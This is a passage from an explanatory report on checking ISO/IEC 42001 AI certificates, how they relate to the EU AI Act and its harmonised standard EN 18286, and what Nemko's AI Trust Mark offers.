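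One accreditation is enough for most buyers, and the auditors' experience with similar AI systems probably matters more than having three. Accreditation from a second authority may help if a customer or tender specifies a particular one.

### Checking a certificate

The same checks work for a company choosing a certifier and for a customer who receives a supplier's certificate.

1. **Issuer.** Find the full legal name. Nemko's *Sertifikat* (2026), a certificate for the standards body Dansk Standard, names Nemko Scandinavia AS and gives its Norwegian enterprise number. It covers ISO 9001 and ISO 14001. If an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has only the word "Nemko" or a logo, ask which company issued it.

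2. **Accreditation mark.** Look for the mark of a national authority such as UKAS or RvA. A certifier's own logo is not an accreditation mark. Certifiers do not have to print the authority's mark, so its absence is a reason to ask questions, not proof that the certifier lacks accreditation.

3. **Register entry.** Look up the issuer on the authority's website and check that its entry includes ISO/IEC 42001, possibly under a national designation. Nemko Scandinavia's entry of March 2026 would fail this test despite its nine other ISO standards.

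4. **Scope.** Read which activities, products, services and sites the certificate covers. The sites may be in a separate document, as they are for Dansk Standard, so ask for that too. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability behind it and state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. If either is missing, the issuer may not be following ISO/IEC 42006.

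5. **Current status.** A certificate can look valid after the certifier has suspended it. Certification bodies must confirm a certificate's status on request, and Nemko has an online Certificate Finder for its own.

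## Using the certificate alongside the EU AI Act and its harmonised standards

The EU AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system (or has one developed) and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove that a provider has met these duties. Nemko Digital says that certification does not automatically establish compliance with every obligation in the Act.

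### How presumption of conformity works

The Act describes the results that a high-risk system must achieve, such as adequate accuracy and human oversight, and mostly leaves the technical solution to the provider. Harmonised standards supply the detail. They come about in four steps:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard on a particular subject.
2. A committee of experts drafts it, and the national standards bodies vote on it.
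3. The Commission checks the finished text against the Act.
4. If the text reflects the law accurately, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the standard is cited, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the provider's compliance has to disprove it. An annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption covers only those articles.

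Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider can use another standard or its own technical solution, but must then show that it satisfies the law.

ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such presumption. The European Commission concluded that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it requested a new standard. The Commission's AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that the two were not fully aligned, as Adam Leon Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

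The mismatch is clearest in how the two standards treat risk. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company assesses risks against its own objectives and criteria. The new standard defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people, property or the environment, and it defines "quality" as meeting regulatory requirements. A company could accept a risk under its own criteria, record the decision properly, pass its ISO/IEC 42001 audit and still break the law.

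A supplier can correctly say that its management system conforms to a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001, which is the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001. This may mislead buyers, because a European standard is not necessarily a harmonised standard under the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, the only harmonised standard so far is EN 18286.

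### JTC 21 and EN 18286

CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC, the committee adopts suitable international standards and writes its own where European law or the European market needs something different.

The Commission's request for standards to support the AI Act covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management. The standards bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025.

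The first result is EN 18286:2026, *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the standard's approval to June 2026, and the formal vote closed on 11 June, but the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 24 July.

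The Official Journal has since cited EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert gives the date as 14 October 2026 and the legal act as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. European Parliament Research confirms the month. Some older material is now out of date, such as the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which labels the standard "Not Harmonized".

The law is not entirely clear on how the presumption applies to Article 17. In its standardisation request, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the AI systems themselves. The 2026 amendments, however, refer to a presumption for the part of the Act that contains Article 17. Authorities will probably accept EN 18286 as strong evidence of a compliant quality management system, but a company with a lot at stake should ask a lawyer.

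EN 18286 also covers only part of what a provider needs. A company could follow every clause and still have a system that is too inaccurate or that nobody can properly oversee. The standards on accuracy and human oversight are still in development, so providers have to work from the text of the Act, drafts or other specifications.

On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards bodies develop the EU's AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

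### When the high-risk rules apply

Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used in hiring;
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, listed in Annex I.

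The postponement comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which gives the late standards as one reason for changing the Act. The Omnibus also extends the Act's simplified quality management system, previously offered only to microenterprises, to all small and medium-sized companies. "Small mid-caps", which are larger, do not get the simplified system, but authorities must take their size into account.

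A provider of an Annex III system therefore has about a year from December 2026, which is enough time to get ISO/IEC 42001 certification if it takes the three to six months that van der Laan suggested. But a company that works only on the certificate during those months may have barely started on the legal requirements by mid-2027.

### ISO/IEC 42001 compared with Article 17

The table compares the two systems on six subjects. The EN 18286 clause numbers come from the October 2025 draft, which iTeh Standards reproduces in part. Some clause numbers differ in the final standard.

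| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | Article 17 and EN 18286 | What a certified provider must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory strategy | The company decides which outside requirements its management system will address (clause 4) | A written strategy for complying with the Act (4.4) | The strategy, with a method for meeting each legal requirement |
| Design and validation | A process for verification and validation, with criteria the company chooses (A.6.2.4) | Procedures for designing, testing and validating high-risk systems (8.3, 8.4) | Evidence for each system that it meets the Act's requirements |
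| Data management | Five controls on data for AI systems (A.7) | Procedures for handling data, from collection to retention (8.5) | Checks against the Act's quality criteria for training, validation and testing data |
| Post-market monitoring | Monitoring of systems in operation (A.6.2.6) | A monitoring system for the whole time a product is in use (9.4) | A plan for collecting data from users and checking that the system still complies |
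| Incident reporting | A plan for telling users about incidents (A.8.4) | Procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities (9.5) | The legal definition of a serious incident, the deadlines and a person responsible for reporting |
| Contact with authorities | Decisions on what to communicate, when and to whom (clause 7) | Procedures for dealing with authorities, customers and others (7.3) | A named contact and documents ready for inspection |

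Article 17 also applies to every high-risk system a company provides, whereas the company chooses the scope of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate that does not cover its only high-risk system.

A certified company still has some of what EN 18286 requires already in place. The standard does not require a separate quality management system, so the company can add the missing procedures to its existing management system. An annex lists which clauses of EN 18286 correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001. Document control, staff competence, management review and corrective action should need the least change.

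Suppose the hypothetical hiring firm from earlier has closed its three gaps, obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and now plans to put a redesigned ranking model into use in early 2028. It does not sell the model, but the EN 18286 draft treats an AI system that a company develops for internal use as "put into service", so the firm is a provider. With 400 employees, it is too large for the simplified system.

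The firm can reuse its impact assessment, its quality criteria for hiring records and its monthly reviews of the rankings, but it would need to extend all three. For instance, the data team wrote the quality criteria to suit the firm and would now have to check them against Article 10 of the Act, which sets the rules for data.

The regulatory strategy would be new. The firm must choose how it will comply with each of the Act's requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The draft allows four options: a harmonised standard, a "common specification" adopted by the Commission, another standard, or a technical solution, such as one the firm developed itself. Because JTC 21 has not finished most of its standards, the firm would probably have to use the last two options for much of this work and revise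 its choices later.

Incident reporting would be the biggest change for the recruiters. If a monthly review found that the model ranks women lower than equally qualified men, the firm would record the problem, look for the cause and correct it under ISO/IEC 42001. Under the Act, a serious incident includes a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. The firm may therefore also have to report the problem to an authority, and someone there needs to know this before the review takes place.

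If the firm had bought its ranking software instead, Article 17 would normally apply to the supplier. The firm would be a "deployer", with fewer duties and little reason to adopt EN 18286. It should ask how the supplier complies with Article 17, since the supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be only partial evidence of compliance. A deployer becomes the provider in some circumstances, such as when it puts its own name on a high-risk system.

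A provider that wants both the certificate and legal compliance should order one gap analysis against both sets of requirements. The gap list should show whether each gap would prevent certification, compliance by the legal deadline, or both. With two separate projects, the provider would probably pay consultants twice to interview the same people about the same procedures.

### Nemko's connection with JTC 21

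Nemko Digital's clearest connection with the committee is Alicja Halbryt, one of its lead auditors, who worked on AI standards in JTC 21 for the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs before she joined the company. Her experience should help clients who need to understand the new standards, but it does not show that Nemko is helping to write them.

The rest of the documented connection is commentary and advice. In January 2026 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights signed an agreement with CEN and CENELEC to advise JTC 21 on fundamental rights. The agreement has an initial term of three years and is reviewed each year, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA*. Nemko is not a party to the agreement.

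Nemko Digital's *CEN-CENELEC and FRA Partnership Embeds Fundamental Rights into AI Standardization* (2026) welcomed the agreement and advised companies to prepare with "effective AI Management Systems", which Nemko Digital sells help with. It also called a proactive approach to standards and fundamental rights "a prerequisite for market access". This overstates the need for standards, because a provider may comply with the Act without using a harmonised standard.

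Halbryt's own article is more careful. In Nemko Digital's *Bridging the Gap Between AI Standards and Fundamental Rights* (2026), she argues that standards cannot fully guarantee respect for rights, for three reasons:

- **Context.** Facial recognition at an office door raises different questions from facial recognition in a public street, but a standard has to be general enough for both.
- **Measurement.** Auditors need criteria they can measure, while a judgement about whether an intrusion is proportionate may not reduce to a number.
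- **Time.** Some harms appear only after people start using a system, or when somebody finds a new use for it.

She still considers standards indispensable, and recommends impact assessments for each context, clear responsibility for risks to rights, and monitoring after deployment. Her argument applies to both EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001. The hiring firm could compare interview rates for men and women every month and still miss a disadvantage for older applicants, because nobody had thought to measure it.

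A buyer who wants an adviser with inside knowledge of the draft standards can ask Nemko Digital whether any current employee sits on JTC 21 or on a national committee that contributes to it, such as those in Norway and the Netherlands. Experts join through their national standards body, so the answer should be easy to check.

### The AI Trust Mark

Nemko also offers the AI Trust Mark, its own mark for individual AI systems. *Nemko's Trust Mark bridges the gap*, a set of Nemko Digital slides (Fernández, 2025), presents the mark as a link between ISO/IEC 42001, which concerns the organisation, and the AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems. The mark's criteria also draw on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

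The assessment has three steps. Nemko first puts the system into one of three risk classes, R1 (low), R2 (limited) or R3 (high), and the class determines the criteria. Its assessors then review the processes and documents behind the system. Finally, an independent reviewer validates the result, and the system receives the mark. Nemko carries out a spot assessment after one year and a reassessment after two.

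The assessors do not test the product directly. For example, they can check a company's documented method for measuring errors and the recorded results, but they do not run the system to see whether they get the same error rate. The mark therefore has some of the same limits as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although it does identify the AI system Nemko assessed.

Fernández describes the R3 criteria as "fully aligned" with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and promises updates as standards appear. The slides date from 2025, before EN 18286 was final, so a buyer should ask for the current criteria and a table that matches them to the Act. A buyer may also want to ask whether the independent reviewer works for Nemko, and whether Nemko Digital may advise a company on a system that Nemko then assesses. The rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 do not cover the mark, because it is not a management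 system certificate.

South Korea has been the mark's main market so far. Nemko signed a memorandum with the Korean Standards Association (KSA) in November 2024, and the two presented the mark to Korean business leaders at a seminar in March 2025. In June 2025 they signed a partnership agreement to develop certification programmes, offer advice and testing, and later extend the mark to medium-sized companies, according to Nemko Digital's *KSA & Nemko Bringing AI Trust to Korea's Fast-Growing AI Ambitions* (2025).

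On 18 March 2026, Samsung Electronics received the first joint award, consisting of the AI Trust Mark and KSA's AI+ certification, for its HRM Remote Support Service. The service uses AI to diagnose household appliances, detect anomalies and recommend what the user should do. Nemko Digital's *Nemko & KSA Award Korea's First AI Trust Mark and AI+ Certification* (2026) says that the certification confirms the system meets international standards for performance and reliability. The Trust Mark involves no direct testing, so any independent evidence of performance would have to come from KSA's part of the assessment.

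The award shows that a large manufacturer sees some value in the mark. It is weaker evidence that the mark helps with the AI Act's hardest requirements, because a service that diagnoses household appliances is probably not high-risk. Nemko Digital's announcement does not give the service's risk class.

Nemko's Fernández notes that a client that has to comply with a specific AI regulation will need "an additional verification step with an accredited body" after it obtains the mark. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring system normally carries out the required conformity assessment itself, while some other high-risk systems need assessment by an outside body that the authorities have designated. The mark may help a provider organise its evidence for either procedure, but it gives no presumption of conformity.
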